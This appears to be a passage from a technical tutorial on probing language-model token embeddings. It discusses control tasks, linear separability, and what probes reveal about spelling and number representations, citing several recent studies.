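In the random-vector control, the researcher replaces E with a table of random numbers of the same shape and repeats the procedure. Held-out accuracy should be near 50%, for the same reason as with random labels. The control is more informative for measures that don't involve unseen tokens, such as whether the classes are linearly separable, because it shows how much of the result is due to the number of dimensions alone.

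A linear probe on hidden states can beat the baseline even when the network is untrained. In the randomly initialised GPT-2 that Li and colleagues tested, a probe labelled 38.84% of the parts of speech correctly, about three times the 12.58% from always guessing the most common one. A network with random weights still gives the same word similar vectors in different sentences, so the probe can memorise each word's part of speech. A probe on the untrained E can't classify new tokens this way.

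Shuffling rows leaves the vectors unchanged but assigns them to the wrong tokens, so " Boston" might get the vector of " although". Unlike random numbers, shuffled rows keep the distribution of the real vectors, including its offset from the origin, range of lengths and clusters. For a single concept, shuffling is equivalent to choosing the positive tokens at random. For several concepts, using the same shuffle for all of them also preserves their overlaps. As *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* notes, if every token in a narrow category also belongs to a broader one, that remains true after shuffling.

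In the dispute over the right angle between "animal" and the step to "mammal", those overlaps were enough to produce the angle from shuffled rows. Nava and Wyart instead kept the category vectors and paired each subcategory with the wrong parent, which moved the angles well away from 90 degrees. The right angle therefore also depends on the correct pairing, which shuffling the rows could not test.

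The control that best suits the city probe is shuffling labels within surface groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a version of it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, on hidden states from two current open models. They tested whether a probe could identify which steps in a model's written reasoning contained enough information to produce the right answer. Early steps succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a step's position.

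Shuffling the labels among states at the same position shows how much of a probe's performance comes from position, because it keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between labels and states. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an average AUC of 0.55 on the shuffled labels and 0.84 on the real ones, so position explained only a small part of the result.

For token vectors, each group would contain tokens with the same capitalisation, leading space, length band and frequency band. The researcher shuffles the city labels within each group, separately in the training and test sets, and trains a new probe. The resulting false concept has as many members as the real one and the same surface features, but no meaning.

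In the earlier example with random negatives, 69 of the 120 test tokens start with a capital letter, and 60 of those are cities. After shuffling labels within the capitalised group, 60 of the 69 tokens still have the city label, but they are not necessarily the actual cities. A control probe that has learned to detect capitals therefore still scores 92.5%, the same as the capital-letter rule, so a real score of 95% would be weak evidence that the probe has learned more than capitalisation. With matched negatives, the control falls to 50% because half of each group are cities, and the same 95% is strong evidence.

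The surface baseline measures something similar, but it receives the surface features directly. The shuffled control measures how much a probe gains from the traces these features leave in the vectors, which may be less than a probe gains from the features themselves. The control is also easy to repeat. If the real concept scores higher than all of 199 such false concepts, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 200.

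Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different replacement for control tasks, called a control function, which discards part of the information in a representation so that the researcher can measure how much worse the predictions get. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. A probe on hidden states from BERT, an older language model, reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fixed word vectors reduced it to 0.39. Nearly all the information was therefore available from the word alone. For cities, the researcher would report the gap between the surface baseline and the probe in bits instead of percentage points, which also credits the probe for being confident when it is right.

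The hardest false concepts to outscore are groups of similar words that share no property. Sommerauer's chains of nearest neighbours are one example, and most of the properties she tested did not consistently score higher than these chains.

### What random vectors can separate

Quigley made the most thorough comparison of real and random vectors, using the 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec tables. The labels came from the McRae property norms, with 76 properties of about 530 words, and from the WordNet noun categories described earlier. For each concept, Quigley tested whether its members were linearly separable from all other words. Quigley then used five-fold cross-validation to measure the AUC of a logistic probe and the prediction error of a ridge regression on unseen words, with the error scaled so that always predicting the average scores 1.

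| Labels and vectors | Words | Separable, real vectors | Separable, random vectors | Median AUC | Held-out error, real | Held-out error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, GloVe | 532 | 76 of 76 | 76 of 76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| McRae, word2vec | 531 | 76 of 76 | 76 of 76 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| WordNet, GloVe | 6,271 | 159 of 171 | 87 of 171 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| WordNet, word2vec | 5,257 | 136 of 143 | 80 of 143 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

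Cover's theorem explains the McRae rows. With 532 words in 300 dimensions, about 99.9% of all possible labellings are linearly separable, so it is unsurprising that random vectors separated all 76 properties. Separability on this set is therefore not evidence that the embeddings encode those properties.

Cover's theorem puts the share of labellings that a linear boundary can separate at practically zero for the 6,271 WordNet nouns, yet linear boundaries still separated 87 categories when the vectors were random. This is because the share is taken over all possible labellings, and nearly all of them split the words about in half. WordNet's categories are much smaller, and a boundary can separate a small group far more easily.

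A linear probe can separate a few random vectors from thousands of others even before training. For example, the probe's weights could be the sum of ten random vectors whose 300 coordinates each have a variance of 1. Each of the ten then scores about 300, because the sum contains the vector itself and its squared length is about 300. Any other random vector scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 55. A threshold of 210 would misclassify only about one of the 6,271 vectors. A trained probe can isolate larger groups.

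Quigley's results by category size fit this explanation. Random vectors separated no category with more than 63 members in the GloVe comparison, or more than 61 in the word2vec one.

| Members of the category | GloVe | Random | word2vec | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 63 (word2vec: 61) | 97 of 97 | 87 of 97 | 83 of 83 | 80 of 83 |
| From there to 100 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 29 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
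| 100 to 200 | 19 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Over 200 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The overall figures of 159 and 87 therefore understate the difference for larger categories. Separability means almost nothing for small categories, because random vectors are separable nearly as often as real ones. Of the 74 larger categories, 62 are separable with GloVe vectors and none with random vectors. "City", "municipality" and "urban area" were separable in both real tables, while "action", "activity" and "content" were among the failures. False concepts need as many members as the real one, because a control of the wrong size would have hidden this effect of category size.

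The prediction errors show the same contrast between fitting and predicting. When Quigley fitted a linear function to all the McRae words at once, without a penalty, the median error was 0.51 for GloVe, but even random vectors of the same size gave about 0.66. On unseen words, the error rose to 0.85 for GloVe and 1.03 for random vectors, so the random vectors' apparent fit was entirely overfitting. On the WordNet nouns, where the words far outnumber the dimensions, the error was high even when the function was fitted to all the words, at 0.89 for GloVe and 0.98 for random vectors.

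The median AUC of 0.95 on the WordNet nouns is also less impressive than it looks. For a category with 30 members among 6,271 nouns, it means that 5% of the 6,241 non-members, or 312 nouns, rank above a typical member. Guessing would put 3,120 above it, but members are still a small minority near the top of the list. This is the base-rate problem again, and it doesn't show up in the AUC because AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives.

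The held-out errors are high partly because ridge regression fits a straight line to labels of 0 and 1. When Quigley fitted a rising curve to the probe's scores, the median errors fell to between 0.77 and 0.86, while those of random vectors stayed near 1. A few concrete categories had much lower errors, such as "musical instrument" (18 words in the McRae norms), with 0.16 in GloVe and 0.05 in word2vec. Cities, countries, fruit and birds had errors between 0.40 and 0.60, with AUCs above 0.98. A small neural network did not raise the median AUC above that of the linear probe, so the probe's flat boundary doesn't seem to be what limits it.

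Ambiguous words lowered the AUC considerably. Quigley initially labelled each noun by its first sense in WordNet and got a median AUC of 0.89. Using only nouns with a single sense raised it to 0.95, which more than halved the share of wrongly ranked pairs. The held-out error barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93, so a researcher who reported only the error would have concluded that ambiguity hardly matters.

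### The same test on a current language model

GloVe and word2vec date from the early 2010s. They store one vector per whole word and come from methods built to produce word vectors, not from a language model that reads text as tokens. Quigley's figures therefore help show how the measures behave, but they are only weak evidence of the scores to expect from a current model's embedding matrix.

The closest counterpart on language models, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), tests hidden states. It uses a support vector machine with practically no tolerance for errors to look for a boundary between scientific abstracts on different topics. The study dropped economics and quantitative finance because they had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Some of the models have more dimensions than that, which would have made any two sets separable.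 This precaution was sensible but not strict enough. By Cover's theorem, even a random division of 8,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions is separable 98.5% of the time.

Repeating Quigley's separability test on a large model's embedding matrix would run into the same problem. With 6,271 nouns in 4,096 dimensions instead of 300, almost every labelling is separable, so random vectors would pass the test for all 171 categories and the comparison would be uninformative. Adding more nouns is hard because the test needs words with a single token and a single sense. Reducing the vectors to their 300 main directions of variation would make the test meaningful again, but it would also discard information. In Quigley's tables, prediction on unseen words kept improving gradually as the number of directions increased.

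Held-out tests avoid this difficulty because random vectors fail them in any number of dimensions. Park and colleagues ran such a test on category directions in Gemma-2B, described in the previous section, and the real vectors passed while shuffled ones failed. A stricter version for a current model would keep word families together, use matched negatives, and compare each category with false categories of the same size.

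## A complete case: do token vectors encode spelling?

Spelling is a good concept for trying out the whole procedure because the labels contain no errors and the vocabulary has plenty of examples for most letters. The model receives only token IDs, so if the row for " cat" encodes the letter "a", that information must come from how the training text uses the token. Itzhak and Levy, in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the embedding layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 each held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly.

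### One probe for each letter

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether a probe can predict if a token contains a given letter. They kept only tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space, and built a separate dataset for each of the 26 letters. For "z", the positives were all the tokens containing a "z", and the negatives were an equally large random sample of the rest. They split each dataset roughly 80:20 and kept forms of the same word on the same side of the split. The probe was a small neural network (an MLP), and the control was the same probe on random vectors.

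Their main table gives an F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J and 48.4 for the random-vector control, which did no better than guessing, as expected. This F1 is an average over the two classes, so it is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced.

Kaushal and Mahowald describe the 93.7 as an average over all 26 letters, but their letter-by-letter scores are too low for that. The four hardest letters, A, E, O and U, scored between 83 and 86, and the best letters scored about 94. Even if the other 22 letters had all scored 94, the average would be at most (4 × 86 + 22 × 94)/26, or 92.8. Sato and Sasano noticed the mismatch and concluded that the headline scores for GPT-J, GPT-2 and BERT cover only the letter "z", one of the easiest. In a similar test on GPT-J that counted all the letters, they got an accuracy of 88.0%.

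### How much of the score is token length?

To measure how much token length helps a letter probe, Sato and Sasano ran their probes twice, once with randomly chosen negatives and once with negatives matched to the positives on length. They also trained two small models, nanoGPT and BERT-Tiny, for the experiments described below.

| Model | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
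| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT-base-uncased | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| BERT-Tiny | 63.3% | 60.8% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so GPT-J's margin over chance fell from 38 points to 34. Length accounted for about a tenth of the margin in GPT-J and almost a fifth in BERT-Tiny.

An accuracy of 84% per letter is far too low to recover a token's spelling reliably. If the probes are right 84% of the time both for letters that are present and for letters that are absent, then for a token with six different letters they will find about five of the six on average, but will also wrongly report about three of the other 20. Long tokens are harder. In nanoGPT, accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

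Kaushal and Mahowald found no sign that GPT-J learns spelling only for very common tokens. If anything, the letters of rare tokens were slightly easier to detect. Frequency could in principle matter because very common tokens sometimes appear in text with their letters spaced out, which would let a model learn their spelling.

### How much of it is grammar?

In English, some letters are more common in particular parts of speech. About 12% of words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. A probe that recognises adverbs can therefore predict "y" fairly well without any information about spelling. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's "y" probe classified most confidently were "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically".

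To test how well grammar alone predicts spelling, they trained probes on grammatical labels instead of token vectors. For one set of labels, spaCy, a standard language-processing library, tagged each token with a part of speech and a type of name, such as person or place. The probes trained on these labels had an average F1 of 52.3, barely above the 49.7 of a control with shuffled labels. They did best on "s" (64.6), which marks plurals, and on "e" and "y" (both about 62).

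SpaCy is designed for whole words, but many tokens are fragments, so Kaushal and Mahowald also trained their own tagger. It took a token's GPT-J vector and returned a probability for each label. Probes on these probabilities averaged 61.2. This may overstate what grammar contributes, because the probabilities are computed from the vectors being tested and may carry other information too. Even so, the average is far below GPT-J's score for any letter. GPT-J's scores also follow a different pattern, with only a slight rise at "s" and the highest values for rare letters such as J, Q and X.

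### Retraining a model on altered text

Baselines can show that grammar doesn't account for all the spelling information in token vectors, but not where the rest comes from. Sato and Sasano investigated its source by changing the training text. Their main model was nanoGPT, a small 12-layer GPT-style model, which they trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text.

They altered the text in two ways. In the first version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a random string, using the same string every time. In "She dreams she is dreaming", for example, both instances of "she" might become "wij". This leaves grammar and meaning intact but breaks any link between a word's use and its letters. In the second, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, so the two instances of "she" became different strings. This destroys nearly everything except word lengths and spaces.

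They trained nanoGPT on each version twice, once with an ordinary subword tokenizer and once with whole words as tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the letter probes.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

With whole words as tokens, replacing each word with a fixed string necessarily reduced accuracy to 50%. The model receives the same sequence of IDs as before, so its vectors carry the same information, but the letters are now arbitrary labels. The 61.2% accuracy on ordinary English means that the way English words are used carries some information about their letters, even for a model that never receives a word split into pieces.

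Subword tokens scored 58.2% on random letters, although Sato and Sasano had expected about 50% because such text has no words, grammar or spelling. The remaining source of the higher score is the tokenizer.

### How a tokenizer gives away letters

The tokenizer in question uses byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pairs according to a list of merge rules, in a fixed order of priority. Where it cuts a word therefore depends on the word's letters. Sato and Sasano give the example of the string " abcd":

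1. The tokenizer joins the space and "a", which leaves " a", "b", "c" and "d".
2. If the rule for "b" + "c" ranks above the rule for "c" + "d", it joins "b" and "c", then adds "d". The result is " a" + "bcd".
3. If "c" + "d" ranks higher, it joins those two instead, and then joins " a" and "b". The result is " ab" + "cd".

So " ab" tends to come before pieces whose opening letters bind strongly to each other. A model trained to predict the next token learns these regularities. Tokens that share a letter in the same position occur in similar contexts, so training favours similar vectors for them, as it does for city names.

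To test this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary was every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space, 36,556 tokens in all. They put the merge rules of each type in random order, so the rules did not reflect English. On text with random letters, the probes reached 62.4% accuracy. When they swapped each token for a random one of the same length, which removes the effect of the merge rules, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

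The results by letter position fit the explanation well. For three-letter tokens at the start of a word, the third letter, which is right next to the cut, was by far the easiest to detect, at 90.6%. The first letter scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. This tokenizer always joins a word's first letter to the preceding space before joining it to anything else, so that letter has little chance to influence where the cut falls.

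Kaushal and Mahowald proposed a different way that tokenization could help a model learn spelling. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" with a leading space, but it splits "dictionary" without the space into "d" and "ictionary", and splits misspellings in other ways. They estimated that a common long word appears in more than 200 different tokenizations in a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, mostly because of misspellings and other variants. A model that has to treat these as the same word would benefit from some record of which letters each token contains.

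They tested this on simple word2vec-style vectors rather than on a language model. With GPT-J's normal tokenizer, the letter probes had an F1 of 63.2. F1 rose to 66.0 when they split 5% of the words in a randomly chosen alternative way, but fell to 62.3 when they did this to 50% of the words, probably because the training text was small and more variety left fewer examples of each token. The effect is modest, but they report that it was consistent across repeated runs.

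### Spelling rules, meaning and family resemblance

English spelling also restricts which pieces can appear next to each other. The letters "ck" rarely begin a word and usually follow a short vowel, as in "pocket". To isolate this effect from the merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary English words into blocks of three letters, so that " enterprise" became " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". This tokenizer splits " pocket" into " poc" + "ket" and " backup" into " bac" + "kup", so blocks that start with "k" often follow blocks that end in "c".

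The probes reached 80.3% on blocks that continue a word and 50.1% on blocks that begin one. Sato and Sasano attribute the 30-point gap to spelling constraints, since only the continuing blocks have an earlier part of the word to constrain them. But it is odd that the opening blocks did no better than guessing, because the end of " poc" limits what can follow, and nanoGPT is trained to predict what follows. Spelling constraints clearly carry letter information, but the gap may not accurately measure how much.

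With the ordinary subword tokenizer, word-initial tokens of up to three letters scored 75.3%, 25 points higher than the three-letter blocks. Sato and Sasano attribute the difference to the merge rules.

Meaning is another source of information about spelling. Words that begin with "sl", such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", often have to do with sliding, just as "grab", "grasp" and "grip" have to do with holding. If the "sl" words have similar vectors, a probe can learn that words in that region of the space tend to contain an "l". To measure this effect, Sato and Sasano grouped the tokens by the letter just before the target letter. For the target "a", words with "ba" formed one group and words with "ma" another. They kept each group in a single fold during five-fold cross-validation, so the probe had to detect an "a" in letter pairs that were missing from its training data.

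On the whole-word model, this cut accuracy from 61.2% to 57.3%, and grouping by the following letter cut it to 57.8%. Sato and Sasano interpret the three-to-four-point drop as the contribution of meaning. But the grouping also removes other cues. It puts nearly all the adverbs in "-ly" on one side of the split for "y", and it keeps " walk" and " walked" together for "a", so shared meaning probably explains only part of the drop.

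To test the role of grammar, Sato and Sasano changed the training text again. Accuracy fell to 58.2% when they reduced every word to its dictionary form, which removes endings such as the plural "-s" and the past tense "-ed". It fell to 57.3% when they reduced words to their stems, which also removes endings such as "-ly" and "-tion". These results agree with the adverb example, but removing endings also removes related words from the vocabulary. If " walked" no longer exists, it can't be in the probe's training set to help with " walk", and they don't report keeping related words together in their main split. The size of the drops is also uncertain because the paper describes these models as using whole words in one place and a subword tokenizer in another. The drops are 3.0 and 3.9 points if the baseline is the whole-word model, but 8.5 and 9.4 points if it is the subword model, which scored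 66.7%.

None of these experiments shows which source matters most in a large model. With lengths matched, nanoGPT scored 66.7% and GPT-J 84.0%, and Sato and Sasano say the cues behind GPT-J's higher score are unclear. Large training datasets also contain word lists, dictionaries and texts that spell words out. *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) concludes that learning which characters a token contains is not fundamentally different from learning commonsense knowledge. That would make sense if a model learns spelling from many weak clues.

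### First letters are easier than later ones

A probe can detect that a token contains an "r" without locating it. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tests a harder task, predicting the letter at a given position. Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate MLP for each of the first five positions, using tokens of at least five lowercase letters with a leading space. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes predicted the first letter with more than 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell at each later position. In Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even the first letter was hard to recover.

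The 80% is probably somewhat too high. Hiraoka and Inui split the tokens at random, so " language" could be in the training set and " languages" in the test set. But such pairs share their first five letters, so they would raise the scores at every position and can't explain the decline.

Kaushal and Mahowald had found hardly any decline in GPT-J. Their probes detected 95.2% of letters in first position and 94.5% in second, and still did better than chance ten or more letters into a token. The small difference between the first two positions gave little support to their suspicion that alphabetical lists in the training text might favour first letters. The two results are compatible if token vectors carry rough information about which letters are present and much less about their order.

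Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, found a similar advantage for first letters without using a probe. They lightly fine-tuned Pythia models on yes-or-no questions about whether a string occurs in a word, using only 200 words for training so that the models would learn little beyond the question format. On words without prefixes or suffixes, Pythia-1B had an F1 of 0.97 for single letters at the start, 0.77 in the middle and 0.79 at the end. On words with a prefix or suffix, it scored higher for meaningful parts such as the "dis" in "dislike" (0.91) than for meaningless strings such as "sl" (0.81). This tests the whole model, often on words of several tokens, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't measure what is in E.

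The models can spell much better than the probes suggest. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of Hiraoka and Inui's tokens perfectly. This is possible because a token's row identifies the token, and later layers can use that to retrieve letters that a probe can't read from the row. When Hiraoka and Inui probed hidden states while the model was spelling, accuracy jumped just before the middle of Llama 3 8B's layers and was nearly perfect at the end. Some of that improvement is ordinary prediction, since a model that has already written "l i b e r" has a good chance of guessing the "t".

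Ordinary training may also leave useful letter information out of the vectors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character-level structure to token embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

### Can a linear probe do it?

All the spelling probes so far were MLPs. Watkins and Bloom used linear probes on GPT-J's token vectors instead. For letter presence, the linear probes' F1 scores were surprisingly close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs, and the linear probes did better on J, Q, X and Z.

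That last result is a warning sign, because an MLP can represent anything a linear probe can and so should rarely lose on a fair test. Watkins and Bloom calculated their scores on all 46,893 tokens made up of English letters, including the ones the probes had trained on. They suggest overfitting as a possible reason for the result on the four rare letters, but they give no score for held-out tokens.

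For common letters, this could not inflate the results very much. With 4,097 adjustable numbers, a least-squares fit to coin-flip labels on 46,893 random vectors would explain about 4,097/46,893, or 8.7%, of the variation. Its accuracy on the training tokens would be about 62%, far from what Watkins and Bloom found.

The risk is much greater for rare letters, because a flat boundary can isolate a small class even among random vectors, as it did in Quigley's tests. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, this should be possible for several hundred of the 46,893 tokens. A probe for a rare letter could therefore score very well on its training tokens without learning anything that applies to new ones.

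Another difference between the tests puts the linear probes at a disadvantage. Kaushal and Mahowald tested their MLPs on balanced classes, while Watkins and Bloom tested their linear probes on the whole set, where most letters are absent from most tokens, which lowers precision and therefore F1. The two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the similar scores don't show that linear probes and MLPs detect letters equally well.

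The first-letter results are stronger. Watkins and Bloom trained 26 more linear probes, one for each first letter, and predicted a token's first letter by picking the probe direction with the highest cosine similarity to the token's vector. This method was right for 98.7% of the tokens, or all but 618. Always answering "S", the most common first letter, would be right for 9.1%. When they sorted all the tokens by similarity to the "S" direction, the top 2,132 all began with "s" or "S".

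They also prompted GPT-J with two examples and had it complete a sentence with the third token's first letter. It was right for 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens. The probes' two-point lead means little, because the probes had been trained on tokens in the test and GPT-J was given only two examples. The two methods mostly failed on different tokens. Prompting hardly worked for letter presence. GPT-J tended to answer yes whenever it was asked whether a token contained a certain letter, even though probes could predict the answer from its vectors.

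Hiraoka and Inui, by contrast, say in a footnote that they used MLPs because a linear classifier could not extract character-level information from the embeddings of the models they studied. They give no figures. The difference could come from the models, the restriction to longer lowercase tokens, the training settings or their use of held-out tokens. Overfitting alone seems unlikely to explain Watkins and Bloom's 98.7%, since most tokens begin with letters too common for a probe to isolate by chance, and editing GPT-J's vectors along the probe directions also changes the first letter it predicts.

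The evidence for linear encoding is therefore good for first letters in GPT-J and weaker for letters elsewhere in a token. The next step would be to train the same linear probes on 80% of the word families, with the classes matched on length, and score the probes on the remaining 20%. GPT-J's embedding matrix is public, so this would take little more than an afternoon.

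## When a linear probe misses a concept: the case of numbers

Hiraoka and Inui could not read letters from token vectors with a linear classifier, but they could with MLPs. A linear probe that does no better than guessing is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The vectors may encode the concept nonlinearly, the labels may be poor, or there may be too few examples.

Poor labels and small samples are the easier problems to detect. Random label errors lower the measured accuracy, but rarely to chance. To check whether the sample is too small, the researcher can train the probe on 60, 120, 240 and 480 tokens in turn. If held-out accuracy is still rising at 480, more tokens would probably help.

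A concept's shape in embedding space is harder to check because the researcher has to guess which shape to look for. Numbers are a good test case because their labels contain no errors and several current tokenizers, including Llama 3's, have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999.

### Ten digits on a circle

Suppose a model stores a number's last digit as a point on the unit circle, with the digit k at an angle of 36k degrees. Then 0 is at (1, 0) and 5 is opposite, at (−1, 0). A probe for multiples of 5 has to separate 0 and 5 from the other eight digits with a straight line.

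If digits lie on a circle with 0 opposite 5 and 1 opposite 6, no line can put 0 and 5 on one side and 1 and 6 on the other. A linear probe's score at the centre of the circle is the average of its scores for any two opposite points. If 0 and 5 both scored above zero and 1 and 6 both scored below, the centre's score would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

Suppose the model also stores a second circle, on which digit k is at 72k degrees, so positions repeat every five digits. For example, 0 and 5 are at the same point. The table gives the horizontal coordinate of each digit.

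| Last digit | Circle with period 10 | Circle with period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 9 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 4, 6 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2, 8 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 3, 7 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

A cut-off at 0.65 on the second circle separates the multiples of 5 perfectly. A probe that can square its inputs doesn't need the second circle, because the square of the first circle's coordinate equals 1 for 0 and 5, and is at most 0.65 for the rest. So the first circle already contains the information, but not in a form a linear probe can use.

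The result also depends on the kind of linear probe. A ten-class probe has one weight vector per digit and picks the digit with the highest score. If each weight vector points toward its own digit, the probe classifies every digit on the first circle correctly. Linear regression has a single weight vector, so its score would have to rise steadily from 0 to 9, which is impossible on a circle where 9 is next to 0. The best fit predicts 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 3.5 for both 0 and 4. After rounding, its prediction is correct for only one of the ten digits.

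The same contrast occurs in a real model. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and probed its hidden states at the equals sign for the first digit of the model's answer. Regression with rounding did badly in every layer. Ten-class logistic regression, an MLP and a circular probe, which projects the state onto a plane and reads the angle, all reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Only the regression probe, which uses a single direction, failed. It would be wrong to report that "linear probes fail" here, because logistic regression is also a linear probe.

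### Reading a number's exact value

Reading a number's exact value from the token embedding matrix E is harder because each number has only one vector. If a number is held out, an ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes has no training example for it and so can't learn to choose it.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared four ways around this. Two were regressions, one predicting the number directly and the other working on a logarithmic scale, with results rounded to an integer. The other two gave each number a fixed code, either its binary digits or the values of a set of sine and cosine waves at that number. These two code-based probes learned to map token vectors and codes into a shared space of 100 dimensions, then chose the number whose code best matched the vector. Because the codes follow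 a rule, the probes have a code for 437 even if 437 was not in the training set.

If x is the token vector and sᵢ the wave code of the number i, the sinusoidal probe's score for i is

(W_out sᵢ)·(W_in x)

where W_out and W_in are the learned maps. For any fixed i, this is just a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. The probe is therefore still linear in the token vector. The waves only restrict how the 1,000 weight vectors relate to one another.

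Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probes with 20-fold cross-validation on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe chose only among the training numbers during training, but among all 1,000 in the test. The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate, and it was nearly perfect on almost every model. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. Accuracy was 0 on random Gaussian vectors and on shuffled rows. The imprecision that earlier studies attributed to the models' representations of numbers came largely from the regression probes those studies used.

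OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number vectors show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, about as few as models with regular waves. The probe's failure rules out only the wave pattern, because the model can clearly work with the values of these numbers, whether it reads them from E in some other form or retrieves them in later layers.

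A probe can also miss a concept because of its own design. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version that learns the frequency, height and offset of each wave. They tried it on the days of the week, training on six days and testing on the seventh. It identified six of the seven days in each of six models, and 11 of the 12 months. These scores are slightly generous because they are the best that each type of probe reached on the held-out items. The errors were always on the first item, Monday or January, and moved to Sunday and December when the researchers reversed the lists. The models' embeddings don't depend on the order of the list, and Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the probe can't handle the value zero.

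### Periodic patterns without readable remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that wave patterns in the number vectors don't guarantee that a linear probe can read properties such as the last digit.

To look for periodic patterns, they listed the vectors in order from 0 to 999 and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the coordinates rise and fall at each frequency. A spike at period 10 means part of the pattern repeats every ten numbers. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, non-Transformer models and GloVe. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had these spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

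They then trained linear probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T. For T = 2 this is whether the number is odd, and for T = 10 it is the last digit. They report Cohen's kappa, which puts guessing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 100% for any T:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T)

A κ of 85% for the last digit therefore means an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85, or 86.5%. Each score is an average over ten-fold cross-validation with three random seeds.

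For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text with the same tokenizer. Most had about 300 million parameters. The models included two recurrent networks, the recent Gated DeltaNet and the much older LSTM. Recurrent networks process text one token at a time.

| System | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
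| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |
| Number frequencies alone | about 0 | about 0 |

The comparison is not quite even, because the LSTM was somewhat smaller and was trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, while the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet in the table were trained with a newer optimizer called Muon. With AdamW, the latter two models' last-digit scores fell to 72% and 70%, still far above the LSTM's. A 4-layer LSTM failed as completely as the 12-layer one. Adding residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, made the remainders partly readable.

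### Spread between classes and spread within them

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's failure by dividing the variation among the vectors into two parts. Between-class scatter measures how far apart the class averages are, such as the average vectors for numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. Within-class scatter measures how much the numbers in one class differ among themselves. They prove that the Fourier power at period T and its harmonics, divided by the number of tokens, equals the total between-class scatter, so the power depends only on the class averages.

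Two embedding tables with one coordinate per number illustrate the problem. In the first, each number's coordinate is its last digit plus 0.001 times the number formed by its remaining digits, so 437 becomes 7 + 0.001 × 43 = 7.043. In the second, the coordinate is the number itself.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.0008 | 83,325 |
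| Best possible accuracy on last digits | 100% | at most 10.9% |

In both tables, the class averages for successive last digits are exactly 1 apart, so the power at period 10 is the same. In the first table, the values for numbers ending in 7 all lie between 7 and 7.1, so a ten-class linear probe can separate them from the rest. In the second, they range from 7 to 997, with numbers of all other endings in between. The probe can only cut the line into ten intervals, and any ten consecutive numbers include each ending once, so its accuracy stays near 10%. A regression could still recover the exact value of every number from the second table.

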